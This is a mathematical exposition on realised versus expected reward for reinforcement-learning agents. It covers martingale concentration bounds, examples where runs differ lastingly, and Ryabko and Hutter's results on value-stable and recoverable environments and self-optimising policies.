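The guarantees in the previous section all concern expected reward, so a policy can satisfy them and still earn far less than its expectation in a particular run. One reason is that individual rewards vary by chance, though this variation averages out in every environment. Another is that one run may put the agent in better or worse circumstances than another. This difference can last forever, and it can't be detected from the expected reward.

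### Splitting the deviation in two

Fix a policy and the true environment. Let $e_i$ be the expectation of the reward $r_i$ given the history before step $i$. This number depends on the history, so it differs between runs. Its average over all runs is $\mathbb{E}[r_i]$, so the value $V$ of the policy over $m$ steps is the expectation of $e_1+\dots+e_m$. Adding and subtracting the $e_i$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^m r_i - V \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^m (r_i-e_i)}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^m e_i - V\Bigr)}_{\text{difference between histories}} .$$

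The noise measures how lucky the agent was at each step, given its situation. The difference between histories measures how good those situations were compared with the average over all runs.

If a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 on every pull, then $e_i$, the expected reward on pull $i$ given the history so far, is always 0.6, and the total reward differs from its expectation only through noise. Now suppose a hidden coin decides at the start whether that probability is 0.8 or 0.2. The expected reward for 1,000 pulls is 500, but almost every run ends near 800 or near 200. At first $e_i$ is 0.5, but after a few dozen pulls it is close to 0.8 or 0.2. In a typical run, noise contributes at most a few dozen units to the gap of about 300 between realised and expected reward, and the difference between histories accounts for almost all of the gap.

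### How large the noise can get

The noise terms $r_i-e_i$ need not be independent, because earlier rewards can influence later actions and later rewards. But each term has expectation zero whatever happened before it. A running total with this property is a martingale. Each term also lies in an interval of length 1, because the history fixes $e_i$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1. From these two facts, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

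$$P\Bigl(\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^m (r_i-e_i)\Bigr|\ge t\Bigr)\;\le\; 2\,e^{-2t^2/m}.$$

Wassily Hoeffding's original inequality was for independent variables. Kazuoki Azuma generalised it to martingales, as the monograph *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) recounts. The proof bounds the expectation of $e^{\lambda S_m}$, where $S_m$ is the total noise and $\lambda$ is a positive number. Given the history, each new term has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so it multiplies this expectation by at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. After $m$ steps the expectation is at most $e^{m\lambda^2/8}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that $S_m\ge t$ is then at most $e^{m\lambda^2/8-\lambda t}$, which equals $e^{-2t^2/m}$ when $\lambda=4t/m$. The same bound holds for the probability that $S_m\le -t$, so the probability that $|S_m|\ge t$ is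 at most $2e^{-2t^2/m}$.

For $m=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the noise is at most about 136 units with probability 95%, or 0.014 per step. Hoeffding's inequality gave the same figure for a single lever in the first section, so the dependence between steps does not loosen the bound. The constant depends on the form of the inequality. A common version, which assumes only that each term is at most 1 in absolute value, gives 272 units. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) includes the sharper version, which uses the length of the interval containing each term.

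*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), a paper on combining expert advice, proves a maximal form of the inequality, which bounds the average noise at a given step and all later steps at once. For rewards between 0 and 1, it implies that with probability 95% the average noise is below 0.014 at step 10,000 and every later step. The average noise therefore tends to zero almost surely, for any policy in any environment, including those with traps.

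The noise in the total reward grows with the number of pulls. For the lever that gives a reward with probability 0.6, the standard deviation of the total realised reward is 49 units after 10,000 pulls and 490 after a million. Hutter's 2002 question about the actual reward sum must therefore be asked about the sum divided by $m$, even when the agent has nothing to learn.

### A coin flip that never averages out

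In one simple environment, an agent chooses between two actions at the first step, and its later actions have no effect. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Action B gives a reward of 1 at every step or 0 at every step, depending on one flip of a fair coin. Both actions have an expected average reward of 0.5 over any number of steps. The realised average is always 0.5 after A, but after B it is either 0 or 1, so its variance is ¼ at every horizon.

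The split shows why a longer run doesn't help. After B, the first reward is either ½ above or ½ below its expectation. From then on the agent knows how the coin landed, so every reward equals its conditional expectation and the noise stays at ½ unit. The difference between histories is $(m-1)/2$ in absolute value, which grows as fast as the reward itself, so dividing by $m$ does not remove it.

No criterion from the previous section distinguishes between A and B here. Both are optimal in expected reward. If A paid 0.49 instead, an agent that maximises expected reward would choose B and would receive nothing in half of all runs. (Whether an agent ought to mind this is a separate question, which leads to criteria that score the whole distribution of reward.)

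The verdict also depends on whether the coin flip is part of the environment or represents the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. We can replace the coin-flip environment with a class of two deterministic environments, one in which B always pays 1 and another in which B always pays 0. With equal weights, their mixture is exactly the coin-flip environment, so the agent sees the same probabilities as before. But an agent that chooses B now falls short of the optimum by ½ per step in the environment where B pays 0, and an agent that chooses A falls short by ½ per step in the other. No policy is self-optimising in this class, whereas every policy is optimal in the coin-flip environment. Expected reward therefore reflects a lasting loss that comes from the agent's ignorance of the true environment, but averages the loss away if the chance event belongs to the environment itself.

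A learning agent's own decisions can also create lasting differences between runs. In a bandit problem, a few unlucky pulls of the better lever may lead the agent to use the worse one from then on.

### Where differences between histories fade

In many Markov decision processes, the present state has less effect on rewards that are further in the future. Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024) used this to bound realised reward in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*. They study processes with finitely many states, and fixed policies that choose one action for each state. In their model the state and action determine the reward, so the noise is zero and all the variation between runs comes from the states the agent visits.

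They show that this variation is itself a martingale, up to a bounded correction. Let $J$ be the policy's long-run average reward, and let $b(s)$ measure how much more total reward one expects from starting in state $s$ than from starting in some reference state. Write $r(s)$ for the reward the policy earns in state $s$, and $s'$ for the next state. The two quantities satisfy

$$J+b(s)=r(s)+\mathbb{E}[\,b(s')\mid s\,].$$

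Solving for $r(s)$ and adding up the rewards along a run gives $mJ$, plus $b$ at the first state minus $b$ at the last, plus a sum of terms $b(s')-\mathbb{E}[b(s')\mid s]$. Each of these terms has expectation zero given the history, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies to their sum. The realised average therefore converges to $J$ almost surely, and with high probability the gap between them is of order $1/\sqrt m$.

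A small variation on action B shows how much the fading matters. Let the reward be 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. The process starts in either state with probability ½ and switches states with some fixed probability after each step. The expected average is ½ whatever the switching probability is, but the spread of the realised average over 10,000 steps is not:

| Probability of a switch | Standard deviation of the realised average |
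|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent coin flips) | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | about 0.05 |
| 0 (action B) | 0.5 |

With a switching probability of 0.01, the expected advantage of starting in the good state is 1 unit at the first step and shrinks by 2% per step, so it totals 50 units. Because this total is fixed, its share of the reward approaches zero as $m$ grows. With a switching probability of 0, the advantage never shrinks, so its total grows with $m$.

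For an optimal policy, Sayedana and colleagues can replace $b$ with the diameter $D$, which depends on the process but not on the policy. The diameter is the expected length of the longest trip from one state to another when the agent takes the fastest route. If the agent can reach every state from every other, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the optimal policy's realised reward differs from $mJ$ by at most $D\sqrt{2m\ln(2/\delta)}+D$. For a diameter of 10, a million steps and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 0.027 per step. Two optimal policies can therefore earn different realised rewards, but with high probability the difference is at most of order $\sqrt m$.

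The same paper states the diameter bound for policies that are not optimal, and this cannot be right in general. A counterexample is the process with a switching probability of 0.01, plus a second action that always switches the state. The diameter is then 1, so the formula allows a deviation of about 273 units over 10,000 steps. Under a policy that never uses the new action, the total reward still has a standard deviation of about 500 units and deviates by more than 273 in more than half of all runs. The version of the bound that uses the policy's own $b$ does not have this problem.

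### From expectation to probability

In the coin-flip example, we can infer little about individual runs from the convergence of the expected average. We can infer much more when no run can exceed a certain ceiling in the long term, because lucky runs then cannot make up for unlucky ones.

Let $X_m$ again be the realised average of a fixed policy, and let $V^*$ be a constant. Suppose that, with probability one, the upper limit of $X_m$ is at most $V^*$, meaning that for every $\varepsilon>0$ the average eventually stays below $V^*+\varepsilon$. If $\mathbb{E}[X_m]\to V^*$ as well, then $X_m$ converges to $V^*$ in probability.

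To prove this, let $U_m$ be the amount by which $X_m$ exceeds $V^*$, or 0 if it does not, and let $L_m$ be the amount by which it falls short, or 0 if it does not. Then $X_m-V^*=U_m-L_m$. By the ceiling assumption, $U_m$ tends to zero in almost every run. Since $U_m$ is never greater than 1, its expectation also tends to zero, by the bounded convergence theorem. Taking expectations and rearranging gives

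$$\mathbb{E}[L_m]=\mathbb{E}[U_m]-\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X_m]-V^*\bigr)\;\to\;0 .$$

So the average excess and the average shortfall both vanish. The realised average therefore converges to $V^*$ in mean, and so also in probability.

Half of action B's runs have an average of 1, so the ceiling would have to be 1. The expected average is only ½, so action B doesn't satisfy the assumptions. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) describes environments it calls explorable. In these environments, a ceiling of this kind exists for all policies, and one policy's average converges to it with probability one.

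The restriction to one policy is necessary, and it matters for Hutter's theorem about average reward, which uses a different mixture policy for each lifetime. Imagine an environment that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and allows the agent a single bet. If the agent bets at step $k$, the next $k$ rewards are all 1 or all 0, with equal probability, and every reward after that is 0.5 again. Every run of every policy has a long-term average of exactly 0.5, because the bet affects only finitely many steps. But suppose the policy for lifetime $m$ bets at step $m/2$. Its lifetime ends before later rewards can bring the average back towards 0.5, so its realised average is 0.75 or 0.25. The expected average is 0.5 for every $m$, which is the best possible, but the realised average always differs from it by 0.25.

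What a sequence of policies needs is a ceiling that takes effect at the same time for all of them. Ergodic Markov decision processes have one. Let $J^*$ be the best long-run average and let $b^*$ be the function $b$ for an optimal policy. Whatever action the agent takes, its expected reward plus the expected value of $b^*$ at the next state is at most $J^*+b^*(s)$, since otherwise the optimal policy could improve by taking that action. Adding this up along a run, as before, shows that for any policy at all

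$$P\Bigl(X_m\ge J^*+\tfrac{H}{m}+\varepsilon\Bigr)\;\le\;e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/(1+H)^2},$$

where $H$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of $b^*$. The right-hand side does not depend on the policy, so the expected excess vanishes even if the policy changes with $m$.

Together with Hutter's theorem, this gives a first answer to his question about actual reward. For any countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes, the realised average reward of the mixture policies converges in probability to the best long-run average. In a finite class, the expected shortfall is of order $m^{-1/3}$, so by Markov's inequality the realised gap is at most of order $m^{-1/3}/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee is weak for small $\delta$, because making the permitted failure probability ten times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. Markov's inequality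 uses only the agent's expected shortfall, so a direct analysis of how the agent learns could give a better bound.

Results for sequence prediction, where there are no traps, show more precisely how the guarantee weakens as the required confidence rises. Earlier work had shown that a universal predictor's expected extra loss per step, compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities, is of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026) proved in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* that the realised extra loss per step is of order $1/\sqrt{T\delta}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their result holds for every computable distribution over sequences from a countable alphabet. They also showed that the power of $\delta$ cannot be improved without further assumptions.

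This dependence on $\delta$ must come mainly from the differences between histories rather than from the noise. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the Azuma–Hoeffding bound on the noise by only about half, but raises the bound of Frey and colleagues tenfold. On some rare histories the predictor learns slowly, and its expected loss at each step is higher.

The way such predictors learn also suggests a square root of $1/\delta$. The total squared error of the predicted probabilities has a finite expectation, as the previous section described for Hutter's mixture. By Markov's inequality, the total in a single run exceeds $1/\delta$ times its expectation with probability at most $\delta$. The extra loss at each step is roughly proportional to the error rather than its square. Over $T$ steps, the extra loss is therefore at most of the order of the square root of the product of $T$ and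 the total squared error, which puts the factor $1/\delta$ under the root.

### Almost sure convergence can still fail

Convergence in probability does not guarantee that the average settles within a single run. In the block example from the first section, block $n$ begins at step $2^n$ and is bad with probability $1/n$, independently of the others. Every bad block pulls the average below ½, and the average never settles, even though the example meets both assumptions of the result about one policy, with a ceiling of 1.

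The second Borel–Cantelli lemma says that if events are independent and their probabilities have an infinite sum, then infinitely many of them occur with probability one. Here one can check it directly. The probability that none of the blocks from $n$ to $N$ is bad is

$$\Bigl(1-\frac1n\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\frac1{n+1}\Bigr)\cdots\Bigl(1-\frac1N\Bigr)=\frac{n-1}{N},$$

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. This tends to 0 as $N$ grows. So after any block there is almost surely another bad one, and the average falls below ½ infinitely often.

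These relapses are very far apart. An agent that has reached block 20, after about a million steps, has a 95% chance of meeting a bad block by block 400, which begins at step $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$. For any practical lifetime, convergence in probability describes the situation better than the failure of almost sure convergence.

If block $n$ is bad with probability $1/n^2$ instead, the probabilities have a finite sum, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma almost every run contains only finitely many bad blocks. After the last one, every reward is 1, so the average converges to 1. The probability of no bad block from block $n$ onwards is $(n-1)/n$, so 95% of runs have none after about the first million steps.

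Noise accounts for almost none of the lost reward. The first reward of a block shows whether the whole block is bad, so each block adds at most one unit of noise. Over a million steps this adds up to about 20 units, whereas a single bad block can reduce the total reward by half a million. The agent can't prevent this loss, because its actions have no effect on the rewards. Every policy is therefore optimal, but none would meet a criterion that required almost sure convergence to 1.

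### Realised discounted reward

The discounted criteria look at future reward from step $k$ on, so their realised counterpart is

$$G_k=\frac1{\Gamma_k}\bigl(\gamma_k r_k+\gamma_{k+1}r_{k+1}+\dots\bigr).$$

The value at step $k$ is the expectation of the realised discounted reward $G_k$ given the history so far, so the two can differ only because of randomness still to come. After action B, the value is exactly 1 or exactly 0 from the second step on, and $G_k$ equals it.

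That randomness may be enough to prevent any convergence, even for an agent that knows the environment perfectly. Let every reward be an independent fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let the discount factor be ½. Then

$$G_k=\frac{r_k}{2}+\frac{r_{k+1}}{4}+\frac{r_{k+2}}{8}+\dots$$

$G_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 written in binary, with a coin flip for each digit, so it is uniformly distributed on that interval. At every step, the value is ½ and the variance of $G_k$ is $1/12$. Within one run, ten ones in a row push $G_k$ above 0.999 and ten zeros push it below 0.001, and both happen infinitely often. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) uses this process to test algorithms that learn the whole distribution of discounted reward, because its exact distribution is known. The paper takes the process from a 2023 book by Marc Bellemare and colleagues and doesn't normalise the sum, so the sum is uniform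 between 0 and 2.

For fair coin flips and any discount, the variance of $G_k$ is ¼ times the sum of the squared weights $(\gamma_i/\Gamma_k)^2$ from step $k$ on. The table gives this variance for several of the discounts introduced earlier.

| Weight of step $k$ | Variance of $G_k$ | Standard deviation at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5^k$ | $1/12$ | 0.29 |
| $0.95^k$ | 0.0064 | 0.08 |
| $1/(k(k+1))$ | about $1/(12k)$ | about 0.009 |
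| $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ | about $1/(4k\ln^2k)$ | about 0.002 |

A geometric discount factor closer to 1 reduces the variance, but the discounted reward is still as unpredictable for an old agent as for a young one. Under the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ or $1/k^2$, the variance tends to zero, so $G_k$ converges to ½ in probability. It also converges almost surely, because the plain average of the coin flips converges to ½ in almost every run, and Hutter's 2006 theorem, which applies to each sequence of rewards separately, then gives the same limit for $G_k$.

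This pattern holds beyond coin flips. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality also works for weighted terms, and it bounds the discounted noise in any environment if the sum of the squared weights tends to zero. For a non-increasing discount, this sum lies between $(\gamma_k/\Gamma_k)^2$ and $\gamma_k/\Gamma_k$, where $\gamma_k/\Gamma_k$ is the next step's share of the remaining weight, so the sum tends to zero exactly when that share does. Hutter showed that $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k\to1$ is sufficient for this. The same condition makes the mixture policy self-optimising for ergodic Markov decision processes, so a discount that gives the agent time to learn also averages out the noise.

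Differences between future histories can still matter, and how much depends on the discount. Suppose block $n$ is bad with probability $1/n$. With a geometric discount the effective horizon is short, so $G_k$ is close to 0 when a long bad block begins. Under the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, a bad block has half of the remaining weight when it begins, so $G_k$ is at most ½. In both cases these drops occur infinitely often. Under the weights $1/(k\ln^2k)$, however, the effective horizon is about $k^2$, and block $n$ has only about $1/n$ of the remaining weight. The effect of a single bad block therefore fades as $n$ grows, and $G_k$ converges to 1 almost surely, although the realised average of the same rewards does not converge.

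## Average reward obtained with probability one

The previous section's answer to Hutter's 2002 question covered only ergodic Markov decision processes and gave only convergence in probability, not almost sure convergence. In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) proved that, for a much broader kind of environment, one fixed policy obtains the best possible realised average reward with probability one. This result, which they extended in the 2008 paper mentioned earlier, is the most direct answer to the 2002 question so far.

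### Upper and lower averages

Let $X_m$ again be the realised average of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$. The definitions start from two random variables,

$$\overline V(\nu,\pi)=\limsup_{m\to\infty}X_m,\qquad \underline V(\nu,\pi)=\liminf_{m\to\infty}X_m .$$

The upper average is the highest level that $X_m$ comes close to again and again, and the lower average is the lowest such level. Every run has both, even if its average does not converge. For example, if the rewards come in alternating blocks of ones and zeros with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the upper average is ⅔ and the lower average is ⅓.

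An environment is explorable if some policy's average reward converges almost surely to a constant $V^*_\nu$, the best long-run average, and no policy's upper average exceeds $V^*_\nu$ with positive probability. The coin-flip environment of the previous section is not explorable, because action B yields an average of 1 in half of all runs, but no policy does so in all of them.

Ryabko and Hutter call a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its realised average reward converges almost surely to $V^*_\nu$ in every environment $\nu$ of the class. The 2002 definition used the expected average instead and allowed a different policy for each lifetime, whereas this one requires the same policy for all lifetimes.

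### Catching up after a late start

Explorable environments can contain traps. Each of the two-door environments is explorable, with a best average reward of 1, but no policy is self-optimising for both. The theory therefore needs a condition on what an agent can still achieve after bad actions.

Recoverability is the weaker of the two conditions in the 2008 paper. An environment is recoverable if, after every history, some policy still attains the best upper average with probability one. The condition doesn't limit how long the recovery takes. Work from 2016 uses the same word for a condition on expected discounted value.

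Value-stability adds such a limit. For every step $k$ and every history before it, there has to be a policy whose rewards $r_k, r_{k+1},\dots$ satisfy

$$P\Bigl(\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r^{\nu}_i-\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r_i \;>\; d_\nu(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon \;\Big|\; \text{history before } k\Bigr)\;\le\;\varphi_\nu(n,\varepsilon)$$

for all $n$ and all $\varepsilon>0$. Ryabko and Hutter explain the inequality by comparing two people. Person B has acted optimally from the start. Person A has taken $k$ steps, possibly all of them bad, and then realises what the true environment is and how to act in it. The inequality compares their rewards from step $k$ on.

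- $r^\nu_i$ is a fixed number for each step, which one can think of as B's expected reward. The average of these numbers must converge to $V^*_\nu$.
- $r_i$ is the reward that A actually receives.
- $d_\nu(k,\varepsilon)$ is the loss A may suffer while catching up. It can depend on how long A has been acting, but $d_\nu(k,\varepsilon)/k$ must tend to zero.
- $n\varepsilon$ allows for chance and for a small lag at each step.
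- $\varphi_\nu(n,\varepsilon)$ bounds the probability that A falls behind by more than both allowances together. Its sum over $n$ must be finite, and the same bound must hold for every history.

If $d_\nu=\sqrt k$, for example, the loss from recovering after a million bad steps is 1,000 units of reward, or 0.001 per step that A has taken so far. After $10^{12}$ bad steps, the loss is 0.000001 per step. If $d_\nu=k/10$, the loss is 0.1 per step at every age, so an agent that keeps making long mistakes may keep losing that much.

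The two conditions lead to two theorems:

- For any countable class of value-stable environments, there is one policy whose realised average converges to $V^*_\nu$ almost surely in every environment of the class.
- For any countable class of recoverable environments, there is one policy whose upper average almost surely equals the best upper average in every environment of the class.

The policy in the second theorem comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, but it may do much worse in between.

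### How the policy finds the true environment

For the first theorem, Ryabko and Hutter construct a policy that maintains a list of plausible environments. An environment $\nu$ is on the list while the probability it gives to the history is at least $2^{-s}$ times the probability the mixture gives. The counter $s$ starts at 1 and goes up by one whenever the agent loses its current hypothesis or the list is empty. For the true environment, the ratio of these two probabilities almost surely stays bounded away from zero, by the argument from Doob's theorem given earlier. The true environment is therefore on the list permanently after finitely many increases of $s$.

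The policy then alternates between two activities.

1. It picks a hypothesis from the list and acts optimally for it. It continues until a step $k$ that is late enough for earlier losses and the cost of catching up to be negligible compared with $k$.
2. It picks a rival environment with a higher best average and acts optimally for that one. It continues until its rewards fall too far behind what the rival predicts, until the rival drops off the list, or until step $3k$. Then it returns to the hypothesis.

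Each test of the same rival has a longer minimum length than the last. Suppose the agent tested the same pair infinitely often. If its rewards fell behind the rival's predictions in infinitely many tests, then an event with probability zero in the rival environment would have occurred, by the value-stability inequality and the first Borel–Cantelli lemma. If instead infinitely many tests reached step $3k$, the realised average at those steps would exceed the hypothesis's best average by a fixed amount. That has probability zero in the hypothesis, because no policy can beat $V^*$ in the long run. In either case, the ratio for one of the two environments tends to zero and that environment drops off the list, so the agent can't test the same pair infinitely often.

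Consider a class of two bandits. Lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 in both. Lever B gives the same reward with probability 0.3 in the first bandit and 0.9 in the second. An agent whose hypothesis is the first bandit pulls lever A and learns nothing about lever B, but the test makes it pull B. If the first bandit is the true one, each reward multiplies the second bandit's probability relative to the first by 3, and each miss divides it by 7. The typical effect is a factor of about 0.36 per pull, so after ten pulls the second bandit's relative probability has fallen by a factor of about 30,000. If the second bandit is the true one, lever B gives a reward with probability 0.9, and by step $3k$ the average has risen from 0.6 to about 0.8. For large $k$, such an average would be very unlikely under the first bandit.

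A test can last twice as long as everything before it, but the agent continues only while its rewards keep up with those expected in an environment that offers more reward than the hypothesis predicts. A test that yields too little reward therefore ends early. The agent then has to recover from not having followed the hypothesis all along. If the hypothesis is true, it loses at most $d_\nu$ in reward while recovering. Because $d_\nu(k,\varepsilon)/k\to0$, this loss is negligible compared with $k$, so the agent can go on testing forever without lowering its long-run average reward.

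The policy for recoverable environments is simpler. It cycles through the class so that every environment comes up infinitely often. Each time, it follows the best policy for that environment until the agent's realised average is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best upper average, or until the ratio falls below a threshold. Then it lowers $\varepsilon$ and moves on. The agent gets close to the best average infinitely often because the true environment comes up infinitely often. The procedure does not limit how much reward the agent loses while it follows wrong hypotheses.

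### Which environments are value-stable

Every ergodic Markov decision process with finitely many states is value-stable, with $d_\nu=0$. An agent in the wrong state must first travel to a state that an optimal policy visits. If the trip takes at most $D$ steps in expectation, then by Markov's inequality it takes more than $2D$ steps with probability at most ½. If the agent has not arrived by then, the same bound applies from its current state. The chance that it is still travelling after $20D$ steps is therefore at most $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. After the trip, the rewards concentrate around their expectation, so $\varphi_\nu$ falls exponentially in $n$, and the term $n\varepsilon$ allows for the reward lost during the trip.

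Passive environments, where actions do not affect observations, are also value-stable when the task is to predict the next observation. An agent that learns the true probabilities can start predicting correctly at once, whatever it predicted before.

A more general sufficient condition uses mixing, which measures how quickly a process becomes independent of its past. Let $\alpha(k)$ be the largest difference between $P(B\cap C)$ and $P(B)P(C)$ for any event $B$ that depends on the process up to some step and any event $C$ that depends on it from $k$ steps later. If $B$ and $C$ are always independent, $\alpha(k)=0$. An environment is value-stable if, after every history, some policy catches up in expectation with a loss of reward that grows more slowly than $k$, and the rewards of that policy satisfy $\alpha(k)\le k^{-(1+\beta)}$ for some $\beta>0$. The published proof splits $n$ rewards into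 a number of blocks that makes one term of the bound proportional to $1/n$, and the sum of these terms diverges. Using slightly fewer blocks repairs the proof, so the result still holds.

Value-stability holds for some partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees only clues to the underlying state. Ryabko and Hutter prove it for such processes that are ergodic and have finitely many states, provided that every possible reward has a positive probability in every state and after every action.

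They also construct environments that no finite process of this kind can describe. Each environment has infinitely many levers in a row, numbered from 0, and each lever gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability. The agent can pull the lever in front of it, move up by one lever, or go straight back to lever 0. Moving earns no reward. Suppose lever $i$ gives its reward with probability $i/(i+1)$. The best long-run average is then 1, although every lever's own average is below 1. To reach it, the agent has to keep moving up, but slowly enough that it spends only a small fraction of its steps moving. If it is at lever $\sqrt t$ at step $t$, its expected average over $m$ steps is about $3/\sqrt m$ below 1, or 0.003 below after a million steps.

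In general, the better levers could be anywhere, and a late learner might be far past the one it needs. It can return to lever 0 in one step and then climb to where the well-informed agent is. If that agent has never gone further than lever $\sqrt k$ by step $k$, catching up takes at most about $\sqrt k$ steps, so the environment is value-stable.

Suppose the agent can only move down one lever at a time, lever 0 always gives reward 1, and all the others give 0. An agent that has moved up $k$ times needs $k$ steps to return to lever 0. This environment is recoverable, but it isn't value-stable because the time needed to return grows with $k$.

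### How far the conditions are necessary

Learning can be impossible when recovering from a mistake takes as long as the mistake lasted. Ryabko and Hutter prove this with a class of deterministic environments that have two actions, $a$ and $b$. In environment $\nu_0$, action $a$ always gives a reward of 1 and action $b$ always gives 0. In environment $\nu_s$, for $s=1,2,3,\dots$, action $a$ also gives 1, but action $b$ gives 2 if the agent has taken $a$ at least $s$ times and its longest unbroken run of $b$ is longer than the total number of times it has taken $a$. Otherwise $b$ gives 0.

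The best average is 1 in $\nu_0$ and 2 in every $\nu_s$. An agent that knows it is in $\nu_s$ can always unlock the higher reward, but after a long time spent on $a$ it has to spend as long again on $b$ without reward. An agent that doesn't know its environment has to do this again and again, because to succeed in every $\nu_s$ it must, for each $s$, try a run of $b$ that is longer than the number of times it has taken $a$. In $\nu_0$ none of these runs unlocks a higher reward. At the end of each run, the agent has taken $b$ more than half of the time, so its average is below ½. Its lower average in $\nu_0$ is therefore at most ½, while always taking $a$ would give an average of 1.

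All these environments are recoverable, so the second theorem still applies, as the following policy illustrates. After $N$ steps, the agent takes $a$ for 99$N$ more steps, which raises its average in $\nu_0$ to at least 0.99. Then it takes $b$ for just over 100$N$ steps, which lowers the average to ½ or less. If no reward of 2 appears, the agent starts again with a factor larger than 99. In $\nu_0$ the upper average of this policy is 1, but the average falls to ½ or below by the end of every run of $b$.

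A slightly modified version of the same class shows that the bound $\varphi_\nu$ must not depend on the history. But value-stability is not necessary for learning. If we remove $\nu_0$ from the class, none of the remaining environments is value-stable, but a policy that tries ever longer runs of $b$ will eventually receive a reward of 2 and can then take $b$ forever. Ryabko and Hutter know of no condition that is both necessary and sufficient, and they point out that the corresponding question is unsolved even for passive environments.

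Without the restriction to countable classes, there may be no policy that achieves the best average reward in every environment. An example is the class of all infinite sequences of zeros and ones, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next symbol. Each of these environments is value-stable, but for every deterministic policy there is a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. For every random policy there is a sequence on which each guess is correct with probability at most ½, so the policy's expected average reward is at most ½, when the best is 1.

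Countability and value-stability together are sufficient for a class to be learnable, but countability is not necessary. Earlier algorithms already succeeded for the set of all finite ergodic Markov decision processes, which is uncountable because transition probabilities can be any real numbers between 0 and 1. Ryabko and Hutter say that perhaps the main open problem is to find out when the countability requirement can be dropped.

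### Environments with irreversible losses

In an environment with traps, the best average reward still attainable depends on the history. The 2008 paper defines the worst-case value $W^*_\nu$ as the greatest lower bound of these averages over all possible histories. The definition requires a definite best average after every history, which excludes the coin-flip environment.

A hypothetical machine earns 0.9 per step when operated well. Careless use can damage it permanently, and the most it can then earn is 0.7 per step, which is the worst-case value. An agent that does not know which actions cause the damage may well cause it while learning, but it can still learn to operate the damaged machine well.

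Ryabko and Hutter prove that this is possible in general. They modify value-stability so that the numbers $r^\nu_i$ average to $W^*_\nu$ instead of $V^*_\nu$. For any countable class of environments that satisfy the modified condition, there is a single policy whose lower average is almost surely at least $W^*_\nu$ in every environment $\nu$ in the class. For the upper average to reach the corresponding worst-case level, it is enough that each environment has a definite best upper average after every history.

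The guarantee is weak where the worst trap is much worse than the rest of the environment. If there is also a switch that destroys the machine, the worst-case value drops to 0, even if the switch carries a clear warning and no sensible agent would touch it. The worst-case value is also 0 in the two-door environments and in every environment in AIXI's class that contains a trap with reward 0, so the guarantee is empty for all of them.

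### No rates, and no proof for the mixture policy

None of these theorems bounds how long learning takes. For an infinite class, no rate can hold for all environments. An example is a class of locks, each with its own binary code. The reward is 0 until the agent enters the right code and 1 at every step afterwards. An agent that knows a 20-digit code needs 20 steps to enter it, so each lock is value-stable. But there are 1,048,576 such codes, and the agent completes at most one per step. So whatever policy it follows, after a million steps there is a lock with a 20-digit code on which it has earned nothing. A useful rate must therefore depend on the environment, and it will generally be slow for environments that are hard to identify.

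The construction also requires $V^*_\nu$, $d_\nu$, $\varphi_\nu$ and an optimal policy in advance for every environment in the class, and some of these may be impossible to compute. The proof shows that a self-optimising policy exists, but it does not describe a practical learner.

The theorem also concerns a policy built for the purpose. It can't simply be combined with Hutter's 2002 theorem, by which the mixture policies are self-optimising whenever some policies are, because the two papers measure the optimum differently. For example, an environment might give a reward of 0.5 at every step and offer a single bonus. If the agent claims it at step $k$, the next $k$ rewards are 1, and afterwards every reward is 0.5 again. The bonus affects only finitely many steps, so every policy has a long-run average of 0.5. The environment is value-stable, since no reward is below 0.5. A policy that never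 claims the bonus therefore meets the standard of Ryabko and Hutter. It falls short of the 2002 standard because an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps can claim the bonus halfway through and get an average reward of 0.75.

The two theorems can be combined if the best expected average over $m$ steps converges to $V^*_\nu$ in every environment of the class. The policy of Ryabko and Hutter then satisfies the premise of the 2002 theorem, because almost sure convergence implies convergence of the expectation, and so the expected averages of the mixture policies converge to $V^*_\nu$. This result again concerns expectations and a different policy for each lifetime. Neither theorem settles whether one fixed mixture policy obtains the best average almost surely in every countable class of value-stable environments.

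### The same criterion when the process is known

Control theorists have long studied realised averages under the name sample-path or pathwise optimality. They usually seek a good policy for a known Markov decision process, so there is nothing to learn. *Discrete-time controlled markov processes with average cost criterion* (Arapostathis, Borkar and colleagues, 1993) surveys three decades of research on the average criterion in such processes. Most of this research minimises costs, which is the same problem as maximising rewards with the sign reversed.

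A policy is pathwise optimal if, for each starting distribution, its realised average cost almost surely attains a constant that no policy can beat (see, for example, *On the Minimum Pair Approach for Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, 2019). This definition closely resembles that of an explorable environment. Explorability can thus be read as the assumption that such a policy exists when the environment is known, and value-stability as the extra assumption that makes it possible to learn one.

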